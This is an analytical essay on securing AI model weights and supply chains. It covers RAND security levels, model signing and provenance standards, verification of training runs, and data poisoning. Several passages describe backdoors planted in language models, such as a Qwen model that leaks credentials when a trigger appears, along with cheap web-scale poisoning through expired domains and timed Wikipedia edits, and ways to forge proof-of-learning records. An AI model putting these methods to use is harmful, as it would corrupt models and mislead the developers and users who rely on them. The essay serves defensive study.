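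The invented developer could score very differently on strength, depth and coverage. Suppose it guards the weights with a login program and pays a laboratory to prove mathematically that the program admits only people with a valid password. The checking is as deep as possible, but any employee with a password can copy the weights, so the system falls short of SL3, which requires protection against insiders. Suppose instead that the developer keeps the weights in a guarded room with no outside connection and lets no outsiders examine it. The protection may be very strong, but customers have to rely on the developer's own account of it.

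The developer could also pass all 191 OWASP requirements using only quick tests by its own staff. Coverage would be full but shallow, and a customer would learn very little about which attackers would fail. A contract that specifies only "level 3 security" allows all of these readings.

### Do SL3 controls stop SL3 attackers?

Suppose a developer has put every SL3 control in place and concludes that crime syndicates and insiders will fail to steal its weights. That conclusion depends on four premises: the list of attack vectors covers every way the attackers could get in, each control stops the attacks it is meant to stop, the developer has implemented every control correctly, and the attackers will not become more capable than they were when RAND graded them.

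RAND assumes that its experts don't know about some attack vectors, particularly those used by state attackers, so this gap is probably smaller at SL3. The way RAND sorted the measures creates a less obvious gap. RAND treated a score of 1 as infeasible, but the example of the amateur suggests that a 1 stands for any chance of success below 20%. If so, a vector that gave a crime syndicate a 10% chance of success would not, on its score alone, have put any measure on the SL3 list.

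There is even less evidence about how well the controls work. The feasibility scores are for attacks on an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. They show why a developer needs stronger protection, but not how often a syndicate would still succeed against SL3 controls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues came closer to measuring this for research secrets by asking experts to rate both attacks and defences and comparing the two, but those ratings are also opinions.

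The 2024 report's experts also disagreed about individual measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer reduces the number of people with access, for example to the "low tens". Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. They were also split on limits to how fast a system may send out data, which some called extremely useful and others ineffective.

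RAND's scores refer to a single operation, but a control that nearly always works can still fail against enough attempts. If 20 groups each made one independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Correct implementation often fails in mundane ways. RAND recounts that the breach of LastPass, a password manager, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and that a fix had been available for more than two years. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The company closed the route the day it found out, but it had been open for several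 weeks. Nobody took any weights, so the incident doesn't show that Anthropic's protection of its weights had failed, but it shows how long a flaw in access control can go unnoticed even at a company with its own published security standard.

Attackers also change over time. The 2024 scores include an attacker's willingness to accept the costs and risks, so a score can rise when a model becomes more valuable, even if nobody's skills improve. RAND also defines attackers by their staff and budget, and the same ten professionals can do more once software does part of their work. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) mentioned that somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Developers have released much more capable models since then.

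Redundancy is the best argument for the inference. SL3 requires two independent layers, so one overlooked vector or one faulty control should not be enough for a theft. The benefit depends on the layers actually being independent. If the same administrator runs both, a single stolen account may open both.

RAND's defenders can reply that RAND never made this inference. The 2024 report calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and offers them as a starting point for planning. On this reading, a list is most informative when a developer falls well short of it. If the invented developer has no programme against insider threats and lets every engineer copy the weights, it very probably cannot withstand an insider, whatever else it has done. A developer can also use the levels to identify slow work, such as a new building, that it has to begin years before it needs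 the result.

The reply is persuasive about planning, but it gives customers less assurance than the level's name suggests. An auditor can check that a developer has implemented the SL3 controls. To claim that crime syndicates cannot steal its weights, the developer needs a separate assurance case that lists the four premises as assumptions and the known gaps as defeaters.

### What developers have said about their level

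For a long time, outsiders had little more than informed guesses about developers' security levels. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said in her 2025 talk that nobody states these levels publicly. She thought that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few very advanced ones might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower.

In the same month, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company had implemented its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards, which include protection of the weights against theft. Anthropic's ASL scale ties protections to the danger a model could pose, and it covers misuse by customers as well as theft. Meeting ASL-3 therefore does not establish that a company meets SL3, or vice versa.

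More specific ratings appeared in December 2026, though not from the companies. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report that placed both developers at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company responded immediately. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen added that stronger protection would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees, all of which could slow the development of new models.

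Gupta takes the ratings to suggest that the companies' protections can deter cybercriminals. This again infers an outcome from a security level, and here even the rating doesn't support the inference, because a company just below SL3 lacks some of the protection that RAND recommends against crime syndicates.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It also said that no leading developer had reached the required level. RAND places insiders in OC3, so Anthropic's security may fall short even against attackers less capable than states. Companies seldom gain by understating their own security, so this admission is more credible than a rating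 from unnamed sources.

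## Provenance records and signatures

Signatures and provenance records address the risk that a developer sends a customer the wrong file. This could happen at any of RAND's levels, which concern theft of the weights. A signature identifies who vouched for a file, and a provenance record lists the data, code and machines used to produce it and who ran the process. Anyone can forge an unsigned record, so an attestation combines the two in a signed statement about an artifact, tied to it by a digest.

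### Signing a release

The invented developer's release is a folder of files. Suppose it holds 30 files of weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which determines how the model splits text into tokens. Signing and checking the release takes five steps:

1. The developer's signing program computes a digest of each of the 32 files. It has to read all 140 gigabytes, which takes a little over two minutes at one gigabyte per second.
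2. The program writes the file names and digests into a list, the manifest, which is only a few kilobytes long.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file beside the model, so the weights stay as they were.
4. It enters the signature in a public log, designed so that nobody can alter or delete an entry unnoticed.
5. The customer's program recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the log entry. Only then does it load the model. The order matters because a malicious file in an older format can run code as soon as it loads.

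*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for such signatures. One signature covers the whole manifest. If each file had its own signature, an attacker could combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine tokenizer from another, and every check would pass. A model and its tokenizer must share a vocabulary, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, so a mismatched pair could turn text into nonsense.

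The customer must also tell the program whose signature to expect. Anyone can sign a model, so an attacker's model can carry the attacker's own valid signature. The signing tool announced in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the signer's identity and the login service that confirmed it. As with a published digest, the customer has to get the expected identity through a channel the attacker does not control.

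### What each scheme adds

Several schemes have overlapping purposes, and one release can use most of them at once. In-toto supplies the basic signed statement, which has a subject that identifies files by their digests and a predicate that holds whatever the signer wants to state about them. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for the foundation's tool, a model's manifest is a statement of this kind.

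A developer can also issue an in-toto statement for every step in the pipeline. One statement records that the cleaning program read the raw documents and wrote a cleaned dataset, and another that the training program read a dataset and wrote a checkpoint. If the digests of the cleaned dataset and the dataset that training read differ, somebody changed the data in between. The developer can also sign a plan of who may carry out each step, so that a verifier notices a statement from the wrong person. None of this would reveal a cleaning program that itself added bad documents, because the two dataset digests would still match.

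Sigstore lets developers sign releases without keeping a secret key for years, during which they may lose it or leave it on a laptop. Its "keyless" signing still uses a key, but only briefly. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a new key for about ten minutes. The signer uses the key and then discards it. A public log preserves evidence that the signature dates from those minutes, so customers can still check it years later. The developer can also search the log for signatures in its name that it did not make. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the in-toto statement and its signature go into an envelope, which goes into a Sigstore bundle.

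A public log lets competitors see that a developer signed something and when. The hypothetical developer has only two licensed customers and may prefer a private log. The OMS model-signing format permits private logs, as well as company certificates and plain long-lived keys, so an OMS signature doesn't guarantee that there is a public log entry.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how much a customer can trust the record of a build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. The current version is 1.2, and its build levels run from 1 to 3, with 0 for software that meets none of them. The table condenses the summary from SLSA version 1.0.

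| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Against mistakes and missing documentation |
| 2 | A signed record generated by a hosted build platform | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Against tampering during the build |

Two attacks illustrate the difference between the upper levels. At Codecov, attackers used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which users downloaded its software. A provenance record would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build. At SolarWinds, intruders got into the build platform and added malicious code during each build, so an ordinary record would have looked right. The higher levels make it harder for such intruders to forge the record.

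Version 1.2 added a separate track for source code. Level 2 of that track focuses on the history and provenance of changes, and level 3 focuses on continuous enforcement of technical controls. Neither track is related to RAND's scale.

SLSA does not address malicious producers, and an artifact's level does not depend on the levels of its ingredients. Both gaps matter a great deal for models. If the invented developer treats fine-tuning as a build and runs it on a hardened platform, the resulting model could reach build level 3 even though nearly all its capabilities came from a public model that had no provenance record and was therefore at level 0.

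A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. SLSA's documentation compares it to the ingredient label on food, and SLSA's own rules to the hygiene standards that make the label credible. A machine-learning bill of materials also lists datasets and parent models. The two common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, and Sigstore's signing tool for software containers supports both. These lists are most useful after something has gone wrong. Cesarano and Monperrus report that when researchers found abuse images in LAION-5B, nobody could list all the image generators derived from it. If every model had had a bill of materials, someone could have found them with a search. But a list in a standard format can still be incomplete, because a developer can leave out a dataset by accident or on purpose.

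### Training claims and release claims

These schemes do not specify what a developer should record about a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes six claims about training and six about release. The training claims would be in-toto statements signed with Sigstore, and the release claims would form a CycloneDX bill of materials with the evidence attached.

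| Kind | Claim | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data lineage | Dataset names, versions or digests, and sampling policies |
| Training | Code lineage | Training scripts, configuration and the exact revisions |
| Training | Dependencies and environment | Package versions and the digest of the container image |
| Training | Hyperparameters | Optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds |
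| Training | Compute | Type of processor, and driver and toolchain versions |
| Training | Run metadata | Start and end times, and digests of the logs and output |
| Release | Identity | Name, version and digest, optionally with the signer |
| Release | Format | Safe file formats, and a list of forbidden ones |
| Release | Embedded code | Whether the model comes with its own code |
| Release | Static scans | Results of malware and package scans, with tool versions |
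| Release | Evaluation | Results of basic tests, with their digests |
| Release | Deployment needs | The network, file and processor access that the model requires |

A customer can check many of the release claims directly by recomputing the digest, inspecting the file format and repeating the malware scan. Training claims are harder to check because the customer cannot read a learning rate or a list of documents from the weights. Signing these claims only keeps the developer from changing them undetected after an incident, so separate evidence is needed to show that the recorded training happened.

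Some details would appear only as digests, so a developer could keep its settings secret and still prove to an auditor later that it had not changed them. A digest alone does little to hide a detail with few possible values, such as a driver version, because an outsider could compute the digest of each value until one matched. The developer could prevent this by combining the detail with a secret random number before computing the digest.

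For the invented developer, the biggest gap is that none of the six training claims explicitly covers the starting weights. The developer could list them among the dependencies, but a parent model deserves its own entry. For example, the networking company Cisco notes that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models use base weights from Alibaba's Qwen family, while others use weights from NVIDIA or from Meta's Llama. NVIDIA documents this openly, but its signature on any of these models would identify only the publisher, not the parent model.

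Tan and colleagues' position paper had no test results yet. Cesarano and Monperrus are more pessimistic about the underlying tools, arguing that neither SLSA nor in-toto can represent the ancestry of AI models, because a model can have several parents in several organisations and training does not give the same result twice. That seems too strong for in-toto, whose predicate can hold a list of parents. The harder problem is that the list is only as complete as the parents' own records, and no later owner can supply what is missing. A software company that lost its build record could repeat the build. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a developer cannot regenerate a training record this way, so it has to record the run as it happens.

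### What a valid signature proves

Stated exactly, a successful check establishes the following:

> Someone who could use this key, or this account at this time, signed this manifest, and the files here match it byte for byte.

Even this assumes that the digest and signature methods are sound and that the customer has the right key or identity. The statement does not imply that the release is the latest. An attacker who controls the download server can offer last year's model, with a flaw that the developer has since fixed, and its signature will still be valid. A signature also does not limit who can run the weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE that is meant to do so, although its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

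Signatures work best against file substitution. If an attacker swaps one of the 30 weight files on the server, its digest no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also changes the manifest, the signature check fails. The attacker's best remaining option is to delete the signature and hope that the customer's software accepts unsigned models, perhaps with a warning that users ignore. The protection therefore depends on the customer treating a missing signature as a failed one.

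A poisoned model passes every provenance and signature check if its honest developer signed it. Suppose somebody planted 100 documents among a developer's ten million, and the developer trained on them without noticing. The signature correctly shows that customers have the developer's model, even though that model is poisoned. The records become useful once somebody discovers the planted documents. If the developer kept a digest of each training document, which takes 320 megabytes for ten million, it can establish which training runs included the planted ones. It can then use the digests of the released files to identify which customers have an affected copy.

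Anyone who steals a developer's key can make signatures that pass the check, so a passing check does not prove that the developer made the signature. Customers have to learn of the theft and stop trusting the key. Without a trustworthy record of when each signature was made, they cannot tell signatures made before the theft from those made after it. Keeping the key in a hardware device, which the foundation's tool supports, prevents copying, but an intruder on the connected machine may still be able to make the device sign.

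Sigstore's short-lived keys leave much less to steal, so attackers target the account or the build system instead, as in the LiteLLM attack. A false signature would then appear in the public log, but someone would have to check the log to find it, and customers may already have loaded the model by then. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the general problem as a shift of trust from the artifact to whoever attests to it. An attacker who controls the training cluster, or the system that signs its records, can obtain valid provenance for a poisoned run.

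A quantised copy, which is stored at lower precision, fails the check even if nobody has attacked it. The invented developer's online version might fail for this reason. Whoever makes the copy can fix this by signing it and recording the digest of the original and the version of the conversion program. Cesarano and Monperrus list quantisation among the steps that can give identical output every time. If so, either licensed customer could repeat the conversion on its own full copy and compare digests.

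A merged model combines the parameters of several models, for instance by averaging them, so its record needs to list all of them. Often a stranger has made the derived model and left no record. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists two techniques for such cases, inferring the base model from its descendant and watermarking the weights in a way that survives modification. Watermarks in a model's output are more fragile. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evaluations in which they could become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning.

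People also disagree about what such techniques should detect. Cisco observes that two reviewers may have defensible reasons for disagreeing about whether the same two models are related. At best, these methods can show that one model probably descends from another. They cannot replace a signature, because a descendant can still contain a backdoor.

### Identity and behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior" because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves," as quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

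Two different model files can give the same answers to every question on a test. According to the guidance, fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact. In a controlled experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Their method targets a built-in memory that only some newer models have. The same share of the invented model would be 14 million parameters, or 28 megabytes out of 140 gigabytes. A customer with the original's digest would detect that change immediately, but a behavioural test might need to include the trigger to reveal it.

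A matching digest is also no evidence of how a model behaves. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented processor. When it ran the altered model in a coding tool, the model disclosed a project's credentials once the trigger appeared. A check against Alibaba's signature would expose this model if somebody passed it off as Alibaba's, but a signature check would succeed if they published it under their own name with their own signature.

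In this advice, "provenance" means only that the file matches the one its publisher released, and does not include a record of training. Help Net Security also quotes researchers at F5 Labs, who say that developers of open-weight models mostly do not disclose their training data and that nothing guarantees the integrity of their pipelines. A company that follows the advice will therefore know who published its model but may know almost nothing about how it was made.

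Still, there is a good practical reason to establish identity first, because test results apply to the file tested and a company needs a digest to know whether it has that file. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA launched a suite of model tests in December, based on a list of risks it had drawn up with Microsoft. A good score on that suite is poor evidence about a repackaged copy that has since been fine-tuned. Binding the test report to the model's digest, as Tan and colleagues propose, would let a company check whether the score applies to its copy.

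### Adoption

Announcements are better evidence of who supports model signing than of how many models are signed. The security company HiddenLayer writes that two large model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, "are actively adopting" the foundation's format. HiddenLayer helped write the format, so it has an interest in reporting progress. A hub can also adopt the format while most of its models remain unsigned, and a signature protects only the people who check it.

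Indirect evidence suggests that missing signatures are common. Microsoft and NVIDIA say open-weight models often arrive as bare files, and they tell companies to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. Tan and colleagues designed their checks assuming that reliable signed provenance will not always be available. Neither source reports a measurement of how often signatures are missing.

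Usable provenance is probably rarer than signatures, because publishers have to do more to provide it. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still hoped to add details such as training data sources and hardware to the signature format, in cooperation with the Coalition for Secure AI. A model could therefore have a complete signature in that format and no information about its training. A count of signed models would overstate how many customers can trace what they run. A more informative survey would randomly sample downloads and report separately how many have a signature, how many of those signatures match the expected publisher, and how many models come with a record of their parent models and data.

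## Checking that a training run matches its record

A signed training record can still be false, so someone has to check the computation itself to find out whether the listed data, code and starting model produced the model's weights. An auditor can repeat all or a sample of the computation, or the developer can supply a cryptographic proof or a signed report from the processors that ran it.

### Repeating the whole run

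The obvious check is to run the same code on the same data and compare digests of the results. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government checking every run this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. An honest developer can also fail the check, because two runs with identical inputs may produce different weights.

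The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer starts from the left, because it rounds 100.4 down twice. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains how this happens on GPUs, the processors used for most training. A GPU divides a large sum among thousands of threads. The order of addition depends on how that type of GPU divides the sum and on delays in fetching data from memory. In the paper's experiments, repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical results, but runs on different types diverged even with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings.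 Tiny differences grow because each training step starts from the result of the last. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) describes current frontier training as non-deterministic in general. A mismatched digest therefore doesn't prove that the developer lied.

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to remove the differences that arise when the trainer and auditor use different GPUs. Both compute with more digits than the model needs and round after each layer. Their rounded values nearly always agree, but when a value falls almost exactly between two roundings, one GPU may round up and the other down. The trainer logs which way it rounded in these close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of these corrections per training step. The method gave identical weights on three types of GPU, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 language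 model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times, and the log for GPT-2 was about 20 megabytes per step.

The scheme is "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it. To challenge it, an auditor repeats the run and compares checkpoint digests with the trainer's. A binary search through 1,000 checkpoints finds the first disagreement in about ten comparisons, so a judge needs to repeat only one short interval to see who is right. At least one auditor must be honest, and it needs the data, the weights and enough hardware to repeat the run. A 70-billion-parameter model would need training spread over many machines, which Srivastava and colleagues left to future work.

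### Replaying parts of the run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a check that takes less computation, originally so that an owner could prove it had trained a model. The trainer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and logs the data and settings used in between. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. It accepts differences within a set tolerance to allow for rounding. To save time, it replays only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that faked logs contain unusually large ones.

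Later that year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described ways to fake a log with less computing than honest training requires. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that those attacks either could not be reproduced or failed once the verifier used stricter settings. They then demonstrated attacks that needed less computing and worked more reliably. Their finding is more credible because the group included all seven designers of proof-of-learning.

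Fang and colleagues attributed the problem to two features of the design. The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for noise in honest training runs, but nobody understands that noise well enough to set the tolerance precisely, so a false record can fall within it. A predictable rule for choosing which updates to check also lets a cheat steer the verifier towards ones that will pass. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without better understanding how deep learning works.

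Choi and colleagues studied how to verify which data produced a model. This is harder than verifying that somebody did the training, because a trainer who wants to hide its data may be willing to spend more than the original run cost. Their "proof-of-training-data" derives a random seed from the digests of all the documents, and the seed determines the order in which the documents are used. Changing one document changes the whole order, so a trainer cannot feasibly finish a run and then find a more innocuous dataset that fits it.

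A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, an effect that fades later. The verifier next looks for this effect by testing 1% of the documents in each segment of the run against the checkpoints around that segment. The new tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. On a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, they detected invented checkpoints, logs spliced together from two runs, and segments that left out as little as 5% of their data.

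These tests cannot detect extra documents, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. Replaying a segment of training can reveal an addition, but only if the verifier happens to choose the affected segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition to a few segments and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. Their method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data isn't known in advance.

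### How many segments to replay

The chance of catching a false record by random replay follows from a standard formula. Suppose the record divides a run into N segments, k of them are false, and the auditor replays s different segments chosen at random. The chance of missing every false segment is:

> P(miss) = (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − s + 1)/(N − s + 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next segment picked is genuine, given that all the earlier ones were. With 1,000 segments, ten of them false and 50 replayed, the factors run from 990/1,000 to 941/951 and their product is 0.597, so the auditor would miss all ten false segments about 60% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes 258 replays, since 257 leave it at 5.05%.

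| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance that 50 replays miss them all | Replays needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 951 |
| 10 | 60% | 258 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 29 |

Sampling works well against a developer who lied about much of the run, for example by skipping a tenth of the training to save money, but badly against someone who needs to change only one segment. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that later steps can proceed correctly from an altered state. The change can therefore persist in the final model even though every later segment passes.

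The formula also assumes that replaying a false segment always exposes it, and that the developer finalized the record before the auditor drew the sample. In Xia and colleagues' system, the provider seals the record with digests before the auditor chooses what to replay. The auditor samples more heavily from steps whose reported loss (the model's error) or update size looks unusual. In runs of 200 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, these unusual steps included 9 of the 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 with a skipped update.

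On a smaller model, the method cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests, but took 38% longer than uniform sampling in a test with skipped updates. Xia and colleagues also set the sample sizes using knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor would not have. Uniform sampling looks like the safer default unless the auditor suspects a particular kind of cheating.

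Xia and colleagues' more important result may be that they replayed 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Because the replay is exact, the check doesn't have to allow small mismatches that a cheating provider could exploit. The steps to check are sampled only after the record is sealed, so the provider can't predict them, as it could in the scheme that Fang and colleagues attacked. But the system is for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model on many machines might not replay exactly. Xia and colleagues also exclude harmful data that the provider has declared from what the system is meant to catch, because an exact replay of a poisoned run produces the same poisoned model.

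In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the trainer do most of the work. A program on the trainer's machines records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and occasionally repeats a step to check it. With this program running, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long. A verifier can also check whether a particular document was in the training data. But the trainer controls the computer that runs the program, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour or alter its disguised code. A customer might reasonably doubt that assumption when the trainer is a well-equipped developer.

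The invented developer could use replay to address the defeater it left open, which was that an administrator might swap the final weights before the software computed their digest. The training software would send each checkpoint's digest to an outside auditor as it saved the file. After training, the auditor would replay the last segment, from the last sealed checkpoint to the final weights. If the replay is exact, swapped weights will not match its result. One replay is enough because the auditor knows where the swap would have happened. If an administrator altered the weights halfway through training instead, replaying a small random sample of segments would probably miss the change.

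Wider sampling would use much more of the developer's resources. A thousand checkpoints would take up 140 terabytes, plus the optimiser's internal state, which an exact replay also needs. If the segments are equally long, replaying 258 of them would repeat about a quarter of the original training. Even then, the auditor would have checked only the fine-tuning, because Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for pretrained starting weights and the public model comes without one.

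### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A developer could use one to prove that running a stated algorithm on a dataset with a stated digest produced weights with another stated digest. The verifier could check the proof without the data, the weights, or a training cluster. The verifier would have to trust the cryptography and make sure the proof covered every part of the training procedure.

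The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a model's answer to one query, because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the state left by earlier ones, and it often involves randomness. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, could prove one update of an image network with about 10 million parameters. Srivastava and colleagues give the time as 22 minutes, while *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives it as about 15. Training and auditing a comparable step by the rounding method took six seconds.

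Proofs have since become faster. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes less than a second per update for 10 million parameters. If time grew in proportion to parameter count, one update of the invented model could take nearly two hours, and 10,000 updates more than two years. This crude extrapolation suggests that proving every update of a large model is still impractical. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reduces the task by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, including the calculations that determine how the weights should change.

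In Liang and colleagues' method, a developer commits to its finished weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what score the model gets on it. They report timings for models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that size, proving took 131 seconds for the operations they measured, and checking took under half a second. The proof does not cover the training process or the data, although the paper's title calls it a proof of training, and a backdoored model could still pass. The proof also applies to a copy of the weights rounded to integers, which may behave slightly differently from the model that customers run.

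### Attestation by the hardware

Confidential-computing processors can isolate a running program from the rest of the machine and sign a digest of it with a secret key they hold. If the program were a training script that recorded digests of the documents it read and the weights it wrote, the developer would have a record of the run signed by the processor. Training would be somewhat slower, but nobody would have to repeat it or reveal the data to check the record.

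The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the secrecy of its keys. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues notes that commercial threat models for these chips exclude physical attacks. This exclusion matters a great deal when the suspected developer keeps the chips in its own building, but less for the invented developer if it rents its processors, unless the cloud provider helps it cheat.

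The draft also identifies weaknesses in the chips' design. On NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, code verification and memory isolation both rely on the host computer's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could undermine the GPU's report. Current chips also cannot stop someone from combining several permitted operations to extract data, which threatens the secrecy of the weights more than the accuracy of the record. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does not rely on the host processor.

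The Weight Custody Manifest, the 2026 scheme from OPAQUE for locking weights to approved hardware, relies on the same kind of attestation. It controls who can decrypt a model but doesn't verify how the model was trained. According to Pogorelec, a program that needs the weights requests a single-use challenge, and the hardware signs a statement that ties the challenge to a digest of the running program. A key broker releases the decryption key only after checking that the signatures are valid, the statement is fresh and the certificates haven't been revoked.

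OPAQUE says that it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and it runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program. All 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but they test the protocol's logic and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. A developer who wanted to rely on the scheme would have to test it on the actual machines. Even that test would not reveal whether an attacker had already extracted a key from a chip.

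## Data poisoning and the assurance of training data

An auditor who exactly replays a poisoned training run gets the same poisoned model, so a developer needs separate evidence about the data. It could make any of four claims:

1. No document has changed since the developer collected it.
2. The developer knows where every document came from.
3. None of the documents is hostile.
4. The model would behave much the same even if some of them were.

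A developer can easily show that documents haven't changed since they arrived by storing a digest of each one on arrival, where nobody who handles the data can edit it. Recording sources takes more discipline, but a crawler can log the address and time of every page it fetches. The log is weaker evidence than it looks, because an address doesn't identify who wrote the page's content that day. Showing that no document is poisoned is far harder, since a poisoned document can be unaltered and come from a well-known site.

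### Altering public datasets

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied whether an outsider could get chosen content into the datasets that developers use. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can register it and serve different content at the old addresses.

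The researchers looked up the domains in ten such datasets and priced the expired ones. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. They bought six domains per dataset, served only an error message, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

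A second attack targets Wikipedia, where editors revert most vandalism quickly. Developers train on periodic snapshots, and the snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can time an edit to land just before an article is copied. The edit then stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live site minutes later. From past snapshot times and reversion speeds, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They made no edits, and they expect that account bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

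After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets began to publish SHA-256 digests of their images, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. The check gives full protection against swapped images, but it also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched their original digests, so a user who required a match would lose two thirds of the dataset. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper still had no digests. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while editors review it. They estimated that a one-day delay would let editors catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

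A developer cannot check a general crawl of the web against the digest of an earlier trusted copy, because no such copy exists. The invented developer has this problem with a third of its documents.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Poisoning experiments on language models had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are harder to poison in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

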